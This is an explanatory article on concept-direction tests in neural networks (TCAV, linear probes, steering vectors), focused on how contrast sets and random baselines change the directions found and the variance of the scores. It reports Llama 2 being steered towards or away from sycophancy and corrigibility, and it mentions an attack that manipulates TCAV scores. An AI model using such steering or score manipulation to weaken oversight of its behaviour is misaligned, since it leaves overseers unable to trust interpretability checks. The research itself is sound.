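# How the choice of contrast examples and random baselines affects tests for concept directions in neural networks

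## What is a concept-direction test, and where do the comparison examples enter?

A concept-direction test checks whether, and how, a neural network handles a concept that people have a word for, such as stripes, gender or honesty. These tests belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. The researcher collects examples that show the concept and other examples to compare them with, runs both groups through the network, and records the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The researcher uses the difference between the two groups' numbers to find a direction, then treats that direction as standing for the concept. The best-known of these tests began with image classifiers, but language models are now the more contested case because researchers have attached labels like "truth", "deception" and "harm" to directions inside them.

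A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. These new numbers are the layer's activations for that input. A layer of 1,000 units therefore gives every photograph or sentence a vector of 1,000 activations, which is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A single activation often doesn't correspond to anything a person could name. Researchers hope that a combination of activations does, and that striped inputs, for example, lie further along some direction in this space than unstriped ones.

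Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces it to word embeddings, older systems that gave each word a fixed vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which a network encodes some features approximately as directions, from a strong version, in which it encodes all or nearly all features that way. A test for stripes requires only that the network encode stripes approximately as a direction. Running the test without error doesn't establish this, because the procedure returns a direction for any two groups of examples.

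### From striped photographs to a TCAV score

The standard example is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an image classifier's "zebra" label depends on stripes. The classifier has no output for stripes, so the researcher has to define the concept with examples.

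The positive set is a collection of photographs of striped things. It can be small. For one of their classes, dumbbells, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The striped photographs are compared with a contrast set, which in the basic version consists of random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, draw these uniformly from the network's training data because random photographs take almost no effort to collect, while someone has to annotate concept examples by hand (a typical concept in Broden, a widely used annotated image collection, has about 50).

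Next the researcher picks a layer, computes its activations for every photograph in both sets, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart, leaving the network itself unchanged. A linear classifier separates groups with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the striped side. The classifier doesn't have to separate the groups perfectly. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, put the usual accuracy at 80 to 95 per cent.

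There is a simpler way to get a direction, which skips the classifier. The difference of means is the average activation vector of the positive set minus the average of the contrast set:

v = mean(positive set) − mean(contrast set)

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists the difference of means among the standard ways to compute a CAV, along with a variant called FastCAV, which subtracts the average of both sets pooled together from the average of the positive examples. With n₁ contrast examples and n₂ positive examples, FastCAV equals the difference of means multiplied by n₁/(n₁ + n₂), so it has the same direction but a shorter length. A trained classifier can give a different direction.

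Suppose the activations average (4, 3) for striped photographs and (1, 2) for random photographs. The difference of means is then (3, 1).

So far nothing has involved zebras. They enter with the gradient. For one zebra photograph x, the gradient lists, activation by activation, how fast the zebra output would rise if that activation rose a little. (The output here is the logit, the raw class score before the network converts it into a probability.) The sensitivity score is the dot product of this gradient with the CAV:

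S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations on x, h is the rest of the network from that layer up to the zebra output, and v is the CAV. The product is the rate at which the zebra output changes for a small step along v. If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.2, −0.1), its sensitivity score is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output. A second photograph with gradient (−0.1, 0.2) scores −0.1, so the same step lowers the output.

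The TCAV score summarises the whole class by counting signs:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photographs)

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity score, the TCAV score is 0.8. Schnoor and colleagues read values near 1 as a predominantly positive influence of the concept, values near 0 as predominantly negative, and values around 0.5 as neutral. The TCAV score ignores how large each effect is, so a class can score close to 1 from many tiny effects, and a score of 0.8 does not mean that stripes account for 80 per cent of the decision.

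The choice of layer can also restrict the score. If the network applies no non-linear step after the chosen layer, the gradient is identical for every photograph, so the values for all zebra photographs fall on the same side of zero and a single CAV can score only 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues exclude such layers for this reason.

### Reading out, sensitivity and steering

TCAV is one of three common uses of a concept direction, and the three support different claims.

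A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique to study how representations change from layer to layer, and found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. The label can be anything the researcher knows beforehand. For example, *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to language models that read software, mentions the number of lines in a piece of code. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on examples it did not train on, and uses the result to support the claim that the information can be read out of the layer. The classifier inside TCAV is also a linear probe. Kim and colleagues used its accuracy to show that colours were easy to read out at every layer of the network, whereas people and objects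 became easier to read out in the higher layers.

A probe may read out information that doesn't affect the network's output. For example, a layer might encode a photograph's background colour perfectly even though the zebra output doesn't depend on it. Schnoor and colleagues therefore use classifier accuracy to measure whether the network encodes a concept, and sensitivity scores to measure whether the prediction uses it.

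Kim and colleagues tested whether sensitivity to a concept reflects a network's use of it, in a case where they could measure that use independently. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption was wrong. Then they removed the captions and measured accuracy again. A network that relied on the picture should still do well, while one that relied on the caption should fail. All the networks had relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but some had relied on the caption for cucumbers. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched this pattern. This is good evidence that the method works for two crude, well-separated concepts, but weaker evidence that it works for subtle ones, which nobody can delete from the input to repeat the check.

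Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed steering vectors from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows some behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is again a difference of means, here between the two sets of activations at the answer letter. The researchers multiplied it by a positive or negative number and added it at every position after the user's prompt. When asked about a diet consisting only of dessert, Llama 2 praised the idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted.

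The claim here is about behaviour. On held-out questions about corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction or modification), the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the corrigibility vector raised that to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. But a steering vector may not have the effect its name suggests. When Panickssery and colleagues added the sycophancy vector in the same kind of test, the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

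Sensitivity and steering both concern the effect of moving along a direction. The sensitivity score is a derivative, so it describes an infinitesimal step. Steering takes a finite step, over which the network's response can become nonlinear or reverse, and Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degraded the text.

In the usual linear picture, described in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), an input's projection onto a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, so the same vector can be used to detect the concept and to manipulate it. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes this premise. It argues that the linear structure belongs to the model's answers, and that the relationship between the statistics of those answers and the researcher's labels explains when probing and steering appear to act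 on a concept. This dispute is a reason to report readout, sensitivity and steering separately, since success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

### The contrast set and the null baseline

Comparison examples enter these tests at two points, and the literature tends to call them "random" at both.

The contrast set helps define the direction. The difference-of-means formula subtracts its mean, and the classifier uses it as the negative class. A CAV for stripes therefore always represents stripes as opposed to something else. With random photographs, that something is images in general, but it can be narrower. The software page for Kim and colleagues' TCAV describes learning a "gender" concept from examples of female and of something not female. For closely related concepts, they proposed relative CAVs, in which the contrast set for stripes consists of dotted and meshed textures,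 and used these to gauge the importance of stripes to zebras. That test compares stripes with other patterns rather than with photographs in general.

The prompt pairs for Llama 2 are an example of a matched contrast, a contrast set that resembles the positive set in everything except the concept. Matching is meant to keep out confounds, which are other features that differ between the two sets. If most of the striped photographs show fabric and the random ones do not, fabric is a confound, and the CAV will probably point partly towards it.

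The null baseline is the set of results that the same procedure gives when no concept is present, and researchers use it to judge whether a score deserves attention. TCAV needs one because, as Kim and colleagues warned, even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV. In the invented example, if a second batch of random photographs averages (1.2, 1.9) where the first averaged (1, 2), their difference is (0.2, −0.1), a direction that represents no concept. The first zebra photograph still has a sensitivity score of 0.05 along this direction. Because that score is positive, it counts towards the TCAV score as much as the photograph's 0.5 for stripes did.

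Nicolson and colleagues use random images in both roles within one experiment. They train 30 CAVs for a concept, each with the same positive set and a new random contrast set. They also train CAVs on pairs of random sets, with one random set in place of the positive set, and compute TCAV scores for these too. They call the average of those scores "the null", and it is often very close to 0.5. A statistical test then compares the concept's scores with the random ones.

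Replacing the random photographs in the contrast set changes the CAV, and may also change every zebra image's sensitivity score and the TCAV score. Replacing the pairs of random sets behind the null baseline leaves the stripes CAV's score at 0.8 and can change only the verdict on it. A score of 0.8 is impressive if random pairs average 0.5, but unremarkable if they often reach 0.75.

Probes and steering vectors have the same two places to fill, though the null baseline takes another form in each.

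| Method | Contrast set | Null baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Photographs set against the striped ones | TCAV scores of CAVs from pairs of random sets |
| Linear probe | Inputs that carry the opposite label | Accuracy of the same kind of classifier when the labels carry no information about the concept |
| Steering vector | Prompts that end in the opposite answer | Change in behaviour after adding a vector unrelated to the concept |

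Common software makes the two roles easy to confuse. Captum's *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, tests whether a sentiment classifier responds to positive adjectives. It trains CAVs for the adjectives against five "neutral" sets of random text from a collection of poems, then compares the adjectives' TCAV scores with those of the neutral sets. Both scores come from the same CAV classifiers. With only two groups, the vector for "neutral" is the negative of the vector for "positive adjectives", so one score is 1 minus the other (apart from inputs with a sensitivity of exactly zero). The sample output in Captum's published source code fits this, with pairs such as 0.58 and 0.42, or 0.62 and 0.38. The comparison therefore only tests whether the adjectives' average score differs from 0.5. The tutorial trains no CAV on two random sets, so the neutral texts serve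 only as contrast sets.

A good null baseline cannot correct for a poor contrast set. Suppose the striped photographs mostly show fabric, and the network responds to fabric. The resulting CAV may then outscore every random pair by a wide margin, because the network is sensitive to the difference between fabric and random photographs. More random draws would only make that result look more certain. Including photographs of plain fabric in the contrast set could reveal that the CAV represents fabric rather than stripes.

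## Why does changing the contrast set change the direction?

The CAV for stripes is a difference between two averages, one of which comes from the contrast set, so adding photographs of plain fabric to that set changes the CAV. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the group behind α-TCAV, derives the mean and covariance of this difference by treating each set as a random sample from a larger population. The mean and covariance show how large the change is and whether more photographs would reduce it.

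Let μ₂ be the mean activation vector of the positive population and μ₁ that of the contrast population, with n₂ and n₁ examples drawn from them. Let Σ₂ and Σ₁ be the covariance matrices, which record how much each activation varies within a population and how closely each pair of activations varies together. For the difference of means v,

E[v] = μ₂ − μ₁

Cov[v] = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

The first line holds because a sample mean equals the population mean on average. The second holds because the average of n independent examples has 1/n the variance of a single example, and the variances of two independent averages add when one is subtracted from the other.

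The sample sizes appear only in the second line, so a larger sample reduces the scatter of v around μ₂ − μ₁ but does not change μ₂ − μ₁ itself. If only one set grows, the scatter due to the other set remains. Suppose an activation has a variance of 1 in both populations and the researcher has 50 striped and 50 random photographs. The standard error of the corresponding coordinate of v is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. With 5,000 random photographs it is still 0.14, nearly all of it due to the 50 striped ones. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the positive set fixed, so their finding that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, applies only to the scatter from the random examples. Repeating an analysis with new random photographs does not reveal the scatter from the striped photographs, because every run uses the same striped ones.

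Choosing another contrast population, with mean μ₁′, shifts the expected direction by μ₁ − μ₁′. This shift doesn't depend on sample size, so more data won't remove it. It doesn't depend on μ₂ either, so the same swap moves the difference of means for every concept by the same vector. A photograph's sensitivity score changes by the dot product of its gradient with that vector. The swap is therefore harmless if the network's output doesn't depend on whatever distinguishes the two contrast populations, but it can seriously affect the scores if the output does.

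### How the sign can flip

A simple example is a layer with two coordinates, one for the concept (stripes) and one for a confound (fabric). All the striped photographs show fabric, so their mean is (1, 1). Random photographs show neither stripes nor fabric, so their mean is (0, 0), and subtracting it from the striped mean gives the direction (1, 1). A matched contrast set of plain fabric has mean (0, 1), and subtracting that instead gives (1, 0).

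Suppose stripes raise the zebra output while fabric lowers it twice as fast, so the gradient is (1, −2). The sensitivity score is 1 − 2 = −1 with the random contrast and +1 with the matched one. If every zebra photograph had this gradient, switching from the random contrast to the matched one would raise the TCAV score from 0 to 1, even with the same network and positive set.

Partial matching gives intermediate results:

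| Share of contrast photographs that show fabric | Direction (stripes, fabric) | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | −1 |
| A quarter | (1, 0.75) | −0.5 |
| Half | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| Three quarters | (1, 0.25) | +0.5 |
| All | (1, 0) | +1 |

More data makes the negative score more statistically certain. Suppose the two activations are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. With 100 photographs in each set, the standard error of the sensitivity score is about 0.32, so a score of −1 is about three standard errors below zero. With 10,000 photographs in each set, it is more than 30 below. But the added certainty is only about striped fabric as opposed to average photographs.

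A matched contrast avoids this error by subtraction. If both sets contain the same amount of fabric, its contribution cancels, so the researcher doesn't need to know how the network encodes it. Matching examples in pairs also reduces noise. The covariance formula above applies to independent samples. If the activations within each pair correlate at 0.9, the variance of the difference is a tenth of what independent samples of the same size would give.

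Matching has two weaknesses. Researchers can match only on confounds they suspect, and the formula doesn't reveal the others. They can also match too much, on features that are part of the concept itself. For stripes, a contrast set of photographs with parallel lines (fences, railings, ploughed fields) would cancel part of the concept, and the remaining direction might represent little more than colour contrast.

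### What a trained classifier adds

The difference of means depends on the contrast set only through its mean. A trained classifier also depends on how the contrast examples are spread. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, makes this explicit. Its weight vector is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁)

where Σ is the covariance within the sets, averaged over both. The classifiers common in TCAV follow this formula only roughly, but they make the same kind of adjustment.

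Suppose a matched contrast has removed the confound, leaving a mean difference of 1 for stripes and 0 for fabric. Within each set, both activations have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula gives weights of about 2.78 for stripes and −2.22 for fabric. Fabric gets a large negative weight, even though the two sets contain equal amounts of it, because much of the random variation in the stripes activation also appears in the fabric activation. Subtracting some of the fabric activation therefore cancels noise in the stripes activation. For normally distributed activations, this raises the classifier's accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent.

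The same weights can mislead when used as a direction, because a step along them adds stripes and removes fabric. For an output with gradient (1, 2), the sensitivity score is +1 along the mean difference but about −1.7 along the classifier's weights. Switching to a contrast set with the same mean but no correlation between the two activations leaves the mean difference unchanged, but it lowers the average correlation to 0.4. The weights then become (1.19, −0.48), and the score along them rises to about +0.2.

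With logistic regression, the influence of the contrast set becomes lopsided as random examples accumulate. Owen (2007) studied the limit in which one class grows without bound while the other keeps a fixed number of examples. The weights β then usually settle at the solution of

x̄ = ∫ x e^(β·x) dF₀(x) ÷ ∫ e^(β·x) dF₀(x)

where x̄ is the mean of the fixed class and F₀ is the distribution of the growing one. In words, one reweights the contrast population by the factor e^(β·x) and looks for the β that brings its mean onto the positive mean. As Owen notes, the positive examples enter the limit only through their average. The contrast population enters through its whole distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian, the solution is Σ₁⁻¹(x̄ − μ₁), with the contrast set's covariance alone. The fixed vector around which Wenkmann and Garreau's CAVs stabilise is likewise a limit for one contrast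 distribution, and another distribution would generally have another limit.

### Filters and patterns

Brain-imaging researchers met this problem earlier, when training classifiers to tell from a brain recording what a person is doing. A large weight in such a classifier does not necessarily mean that the corresponding brain region is involved. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

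They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. In their two-channel example, only the first channel differs between the two conditions. Its correlation with the condition is 0.83, compared with 0.04 for the second channel. Yet the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the condition at 0.92. For a single filter w, the matching pattern is proportional to Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data together. This formula converts both the example's filter, (1, 2), and the stripes weights, (2.78, −2.22), into multiples of (1, 0).

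Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space*. A filter-CAV is the weight vector of a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. A pattern-CAV (also called PatternCAV) comes from the reverse regression, which predicts each activation from the label. With two labels, this gives the difference between the two classes' mean activations. In a toy model whose output does not depend on the concept, the sensitivity measured with the pattern-CAV was always zero, while the sensitivity measured with the filter-CAV varied with the angle of irrelevant noise.

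To test real networks, they created a known concept direction. For example, they stamped a date on skin-lesion images and measured the change in activations between the stamped and unstamped versions of the same image. In VGG16, an image classifier, the pattern-CAV pointed closer to this direction than a filter-CAV did at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three of their controlled datasets. The filter-CAV was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Comparing against this known direction somewhat favours the pattern-CAV, since the known direction and the pattern-CAV are both differences between activations. The comparison is still sensible for sensitivity and steering, which concern what happens when the activations change.

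Pahde and colleagues also ran TCAV on synthetic birds whose class depended on a single body part, so that a network had to use that part. Scores from pattern-CAVs were as far from the neutral 0.5 as possible in all three architectures they tried, whereas classifier-based scores fell short of that in two. Their measure doesn't distinguish scores near 0 from scores near 1, so it doesn't check the sign. Results were less even when they retrained networks to stop relying on the date stamp, using a CAV to specify what to unlearn. The share of VGG16's prediction that an attribution method traced to the stamp fell from 62 to 26 per cent with the pattern-CAV, and to 54 per cent with the best of four kinds of classifier. In ResNet-18 the share fell from 30 per cent to 28 with the pattern-CAV and 29 with the best classifier.

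Pattern-CAVs do not remove confounds. Pahde and colleagues' proof of robustness assumes noise that is independent of the concept label, but a confound is by definition related to the label. In the fabric example with random contrasts, the pattern-CAV is (1, 1), which includes fabric. With a correlation of 0.8, a classifier's weights are (0.56, 0.56), which is the same direction. Computing a pattern corrects for variation within the two sets, but correcting for a difference between them requires choosing different examples.

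### When the estimators agree

If all activations have the same variance and are uncorrelated within the sets, Σ⁻¹ only rescales the mean difference, so the filter and pattern point in the same direction. The same is true when the mean difference lies along one of the main axes of the spread, as (1, 1) did above. Strong regularisation also brings the two directions closer together. Schnoor and colleagues show that with equally large sets and a large enough penalty, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) returns approximately half the difference of means. In the stripes example, adding a penalty of 1 to each variance changes the direction of the weights from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.4), and a penalty of 10 changes it to about (1, −0.07). The size of the penalty, which many researchers leave at its default, can therefore change the direction.

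Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, compared the two kinds of estimator on large image classifiers. Their FastCAV method gives the same direction as the difference of means, as the previous section showed. They measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between its CAVs and those from a support vector machine (SVM), the classifier that most TCAV studies use. The average over concepts and layers was between 0.81 and 0.90 in seven networks. These directions are close, but a cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, which is enough to change the sign of a modest sensitivity score.

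They also computed each concept's direction 30 times, keeping the concept images fixed and drawing new random images each time. FastCAV's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.83 with one another, depending on the network, while the SVM's had only 0.22 to 0.45. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the fixed concept images and partly to randomness in the SVM's training algorithm. Even if the 60 "concept" images were a random draw from the contrast population, each difference of means would combine one shared sampling error with one new error of equal size, and in a high-dimensional space two such vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. FastCAV's figures should be judged against 0.5, and the lower ones are unimpressive by that standard.

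Neither figure measures systematic shift. The concept images came from the Broden collection and the random images from ImageNet, so any consistent difference between the two collections is a confound in all 30 runs and for both methods. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which CAVs for the same concept had low cosine similarity when they came from different datasets. But a new dataset changes the positive examples as well as the contrast set, so that finding doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast set.

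### Is any contrast neutral?

The relative CAVs of Kim and colleagues make the comparison explicit by using another concept as the contrast set. They observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have similar CAVs. Both CAVs contain whatever separates hair from random photographs. A relative CAV removes the shared part, and for the difference of means it also removes the random photographs:

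μ(stripes) − μ(dots) = [μ(stripes) − μ(random)] − [μ(dots) − μ(random)]

The random mean cancels, so the relative direction does not depend on the choice of random collection, but it supports a narrower conclusion. If a zebra photograph has a sensitivity score of 0.5 for stripes and 0.7 for dots, each against random photographs, its score for stripes relative to dots is −0.2. The zebra output rises with stripes, but rises faster with dots. Someone who read the relative score as a score for stripes would wrongly conclude that stripes lower the zebra output.

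*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) treats every concept vector as a relation between two concepts. Walker trained a small network on handwritten digits and computed vectors towards 0 from each of the other digits, so the positive set stayed fixed and only the contrast set changed. He used both ordinary CAVs and a new estimator, built from pairs of activations along the boundary between two digits. With the new estimator, the vectors from 7 and 9 were similar, but those from 6 and 7 were not. Some difference between vectors is inevitable. If the means of the ten digits were all equally far apart, any two difference-of-means vectors towards 0 would have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. The variation between pairs is more informative. Some were much more alike than others, which Walker explains by how similarly one would redraw each digit to make a 0.

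Walker also tested whether adding the vector from one digit to a second and the vector from the second to a third gives a vector similar to the one from the first to the third. Differences of means always pass this test because the second digit's mean cancels out. His boundary vectors passed much more often than his CAVs, which came from trained classifiers. One would expect this if each classifier also adapts to the spread of the two digits it separates.

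Random data is the usual candidate for a neutral contrast. A random sample of photographs will include some striped ones, but if these resemble the positive set, they shorten the difference of means without changing its direction. If they make up a share p of the contrast set, the difference is (1 − p) times what it would be without them. A more serious problem is that random data has to be drawn from some collection, and somebody decided what went into it. Schnoor and colleagues call the non-concept distribution "rather arbitrary", and exploit this in an attack that manipulates TCAV scores. Artificial contrasts are no more neutral. One of their examples contrasts blue images with pure noise, which gives a direction that includes everything that distinguishes a picture from static. Using no contrast set is the same as subtracting the zero vector, so the direction then includes the average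 activation that all inputs share.

If the network encodes stripes along one direction, changing the contrast set changes only the estimate of that direction. Several contrast sets that all lack stripes but match the positive examples in different ways should then give nearly the same estimate. Such agreement would be better evidence for a single stripes direction than agreement among any number of redraws from one pool.

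The prediction requires lacking the concept to be a definite condition, which is truer of some concepts than others. A date stamp is added to an image, so the same image without the stamp is an obvious contrast. A handwritten 0 has no such counterpart, because an image that is not a 0 may show any other digit or no digit at all. Many concepts that researchers look for in language models are more like the digit. For example, a statement that is not deceptive may be honest, mistaken, fictional or part of a recipe, and each gives a different μ₁.

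## How much do TCAV results vary between random draws?

After choosing a contrast population, such as the network's whole training set, a researcher must still draw a sample from it, and a different sample may give a different TCAV score. In a plain-language summary of their work, Wenkmann and Garreau warn that people could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

An early measurement suggested that the differences could be large. Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial TCAV*, trained CAVs with 50 random seeds and used each one to search test images for the concept. With a CAV for "tail" in VGG16, the search found between 18 and 86 per cent of the cat images, depending on the seed, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Averaging ten classifiers and altering the examples to move the two groups further apart reduced the standard deviation to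 6.4 points. But these figures describe retrieval rather than TCAV scores, and the contrast set consisted of arrays of random numbers instead of photographs.

### How quickly the CAV settles

Wenkmann and Garreau use a theorem about logistic regression with a penalty on large weights to show that a CAV's variance falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. With the positive set fixed, the CAV's deviation from its limit becomes approximately normal as N grows, with a covariance proportional to 1/N. Using ten times as many random examples therefore cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The variance of a sensitivity score falls at the same rate, because the gradient doesn't depend on the random examples.

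The theorem requires random examples on every side of the positive set's mean. It also assumes that the CAV converges, and it covers only the exact solution of the regression, not noise from the training algorithm.

To test the rate, Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they trained 50 CAVs, each on a new sample from a pool that ranged from 1,000 examples for images to 50,000 for text. They measured the spread of the 50 vectors by adding the variances of their coordinates, and repeated the procedure ten times. The models included four image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from census data, two language models and two models that combine images with text.

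They report that the spread falls approximately as 1/N throughout, but their fitted curves differ considerably between estimators. Each curve has the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that would remain no matter how many random examples were added. At one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, the curve for the difference of means falls from 0.73 at N = 10 to 0.03 at N = 300, a 21-fold reduction. The curve for logistic regression falls about sevenfold, from 0.87 to 0.13, and the curve for the SVM falls only from 0.79 to 0.50.

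An exact 1/N law would give a 30-fold reduction, so the SVM hardly follows it over this range. Noise in the SVM's training algorithm is a plausible reason. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspected the same cause when they found that the SVM's directions varied greatly.

### Why the score can keep moving

Wenkmann and Garreau found that, in many settings, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first as they added random examples and then levelled off, even though the CAV kept getting more stable. They attribute this to borderline points, inputs whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. Suppose a zebra photograph would have a sensitivity score of 0.001 with unlimited random examples. A slightly different CAV can change that to −0.002, and the photograph is then counted as 0 instead of 1 in the TCAV score. A photograph with a sensitivity score of 0.5 will be counted as 1 almost every time.

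Borderline photographs share the same CAV, so the signs of their directional derivatives tend to flip together. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra photographs are borderline, and each is equally likely to have a positive or negative derivative. If the signs were independent, the TCAV score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If all 20 flip together, the score changes by 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.1. Adding more zebra photographs would reduce the 0.02 but not the 0.1.

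In the extreme case, no non-linear step follows the layer, so all inputs have the same sensitivity score and the TCAV score is either 0 or 1. If that sensitivity score is near zero, the variance of the TCAV score approaches 1/4, the largest possible variance for any quantity between 0 and 1.

The curves that Wenkmann and Garreau fitted to the variance of the TCAV score imply these standard deviations at N = 300:

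| Model and layer | Logistic regression | SVM | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images), layer 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 (images), layer 3 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| BERT (film reviews), layer 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| BERT (film reviews), layer 4 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

For images, TCAV scores vary little enough that 0.8 is clearly above 0.5. At BERT's fourth layer, a trained classifier could easily give a score of 0.8 in one run and 0.6 in the next. Scores vary even more for the income model. At its first hidden layer, the SVM's standard deviation is 0.24 for the concept "female" and 0.32 for "male", so a single run provides very little information. Using the difference of means instead reduces the standard deviation to 0.08.

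Any estimator's direction can leave some inputs near zero, so borderline points alone don't explain why the difference of means does better in every row. The SVM's CAVs stop becoming more stable, so its scores should keep varying too. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute the variance of TCAV scores to the choice of classifier, based on tests on four architectures and five datasets. They report that the variance fell substantially when they replaced the SVM with the pattern-CAV, which for two groups is the difference of means.

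Aslam and colleagues also propose using the penultimate layer, where each run scores 0 or 1, as a quick substitute for the few layers before it. They measured agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference in TCAV score, and found that agreement mostly stayed above 0.75 for up to four layers back. But an agreement of 0.75 means an average difference of 0.25, which is larger than any standard deviation in the table.

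### How many examples does one vote need?

Schnoor and colleagues use a simple model of a single input. With a CAV from N examples, they treat the input's sensitivity score as normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ²/N. Here μ is the input's true sensitivity and σ measures the noise from one example. The probability of a positive vote is then

P(vote = 1) = Φ(√N × μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

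For an input with a weak positive sensitivity, μ/σ = 0.05, the vote is positive with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69 when the CAV is trained on 100 examples and Φ(2) = 0.98 when it is trained on 1,600. If μ is exactly zero, the probability is 1/2 and the variance of the vote is 1/4 for any number of examples N.

In practice, inputs with very low sensitivity behave like neutral ones. Getting the sign right 95 per cent of the time takes about 1,100 examples for the input above, but about 108,000 for an input with a tenth of its sensitivity. The weaker input's sign would therefore look random in any ordinary experiment, although it would settle with enough examples.

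By the same reasoning, the variance of the TCAV score should not level off for every class. If a class's sensitivity scores are spread smoothly through zero, the share of inputs close enough to zero to change sign shrinks as 1/√N. The variance depends on the square of that share, so it still falls as 1/N. It can stay level indefinitely only if a cluster of inputs has scores of exactly zero or the CAV itself stops converging. A cluster very close to zero would be enough to produce a plateau up to N = 300.

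### One large sample or many small ones?

A researcher with 1,600 examples could train one CAV on all of them, or train 16 CAVs on 100 examples each and average the 16 TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues proposed averaging over several runs, and this remains standard practice.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs of modest size to get a stable TCAV score. They divided 2,000 random examples into varying numbers of subsets, trained a CAV on each subset and averaged the scores. The average varied less between repetitions when they used more subsets, as expected, since averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s. For steering and other uses that need a stable direction, they instead recommend computing a single difference of means from as many random examples as possible.

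Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the budget also changes the score's expected value. In their model, each of the 16 small CAVs gives the weakly positive input a positive vote with probability 0.69. The average of the 16 votes therefore has mean 0.69 and variance 0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 16, or about 0.013. More runs of 100 examples would reduce the variance further, but the mean would stay at 0.69. The vote from the single CAV trained on 1,600 examples has a higher variance, 0.022, but its mean is 0.98.

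In the experiment with 2,000 examples, Wenkmann and Garreau measured how much the average varied, not how far it was from the score that a noise-free CAV would give, so the experiment doesn't settle the question. An average can have low variance and still be far from that score. In the extreme case, the 1,600 examples could be used to train 1,600 CAVs on one example each. In the model, the average vote of these CAVs has a variance of only 0.00016, but its mean is 0.52, so it would consistently make a positive concept look almost neutral.

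Splitting also makes scores hard to compare. If two researchers study the same network and concept, one with 100 examples per run and the other with 1,600, their expected scores for this input are 0.69 and 0.98. Averaging more runs will not remove this difference. A published TCAV score is therefore difficult to interpret without the number of examples per run.

### A smooth vote

Schnoor and colleagues propose α-TCAV, which uses the whole budget for one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no vote with a smooth one. In its basic form, an input with sensitivity score S contributes Φ(αS) instead of 0 or 1. The parameter α controls how sharply the vote changes with S. A very large α reproduces the ordinary vote, and an α near zero gives every input a vote of about 1/2.

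Some inputs have noisier sensitivity scores than others, so for a whole class they first divide each score by its own standard deviation:

t(x) = S(x) ÷ τ(x), with τ(x)² = zᵀΣz

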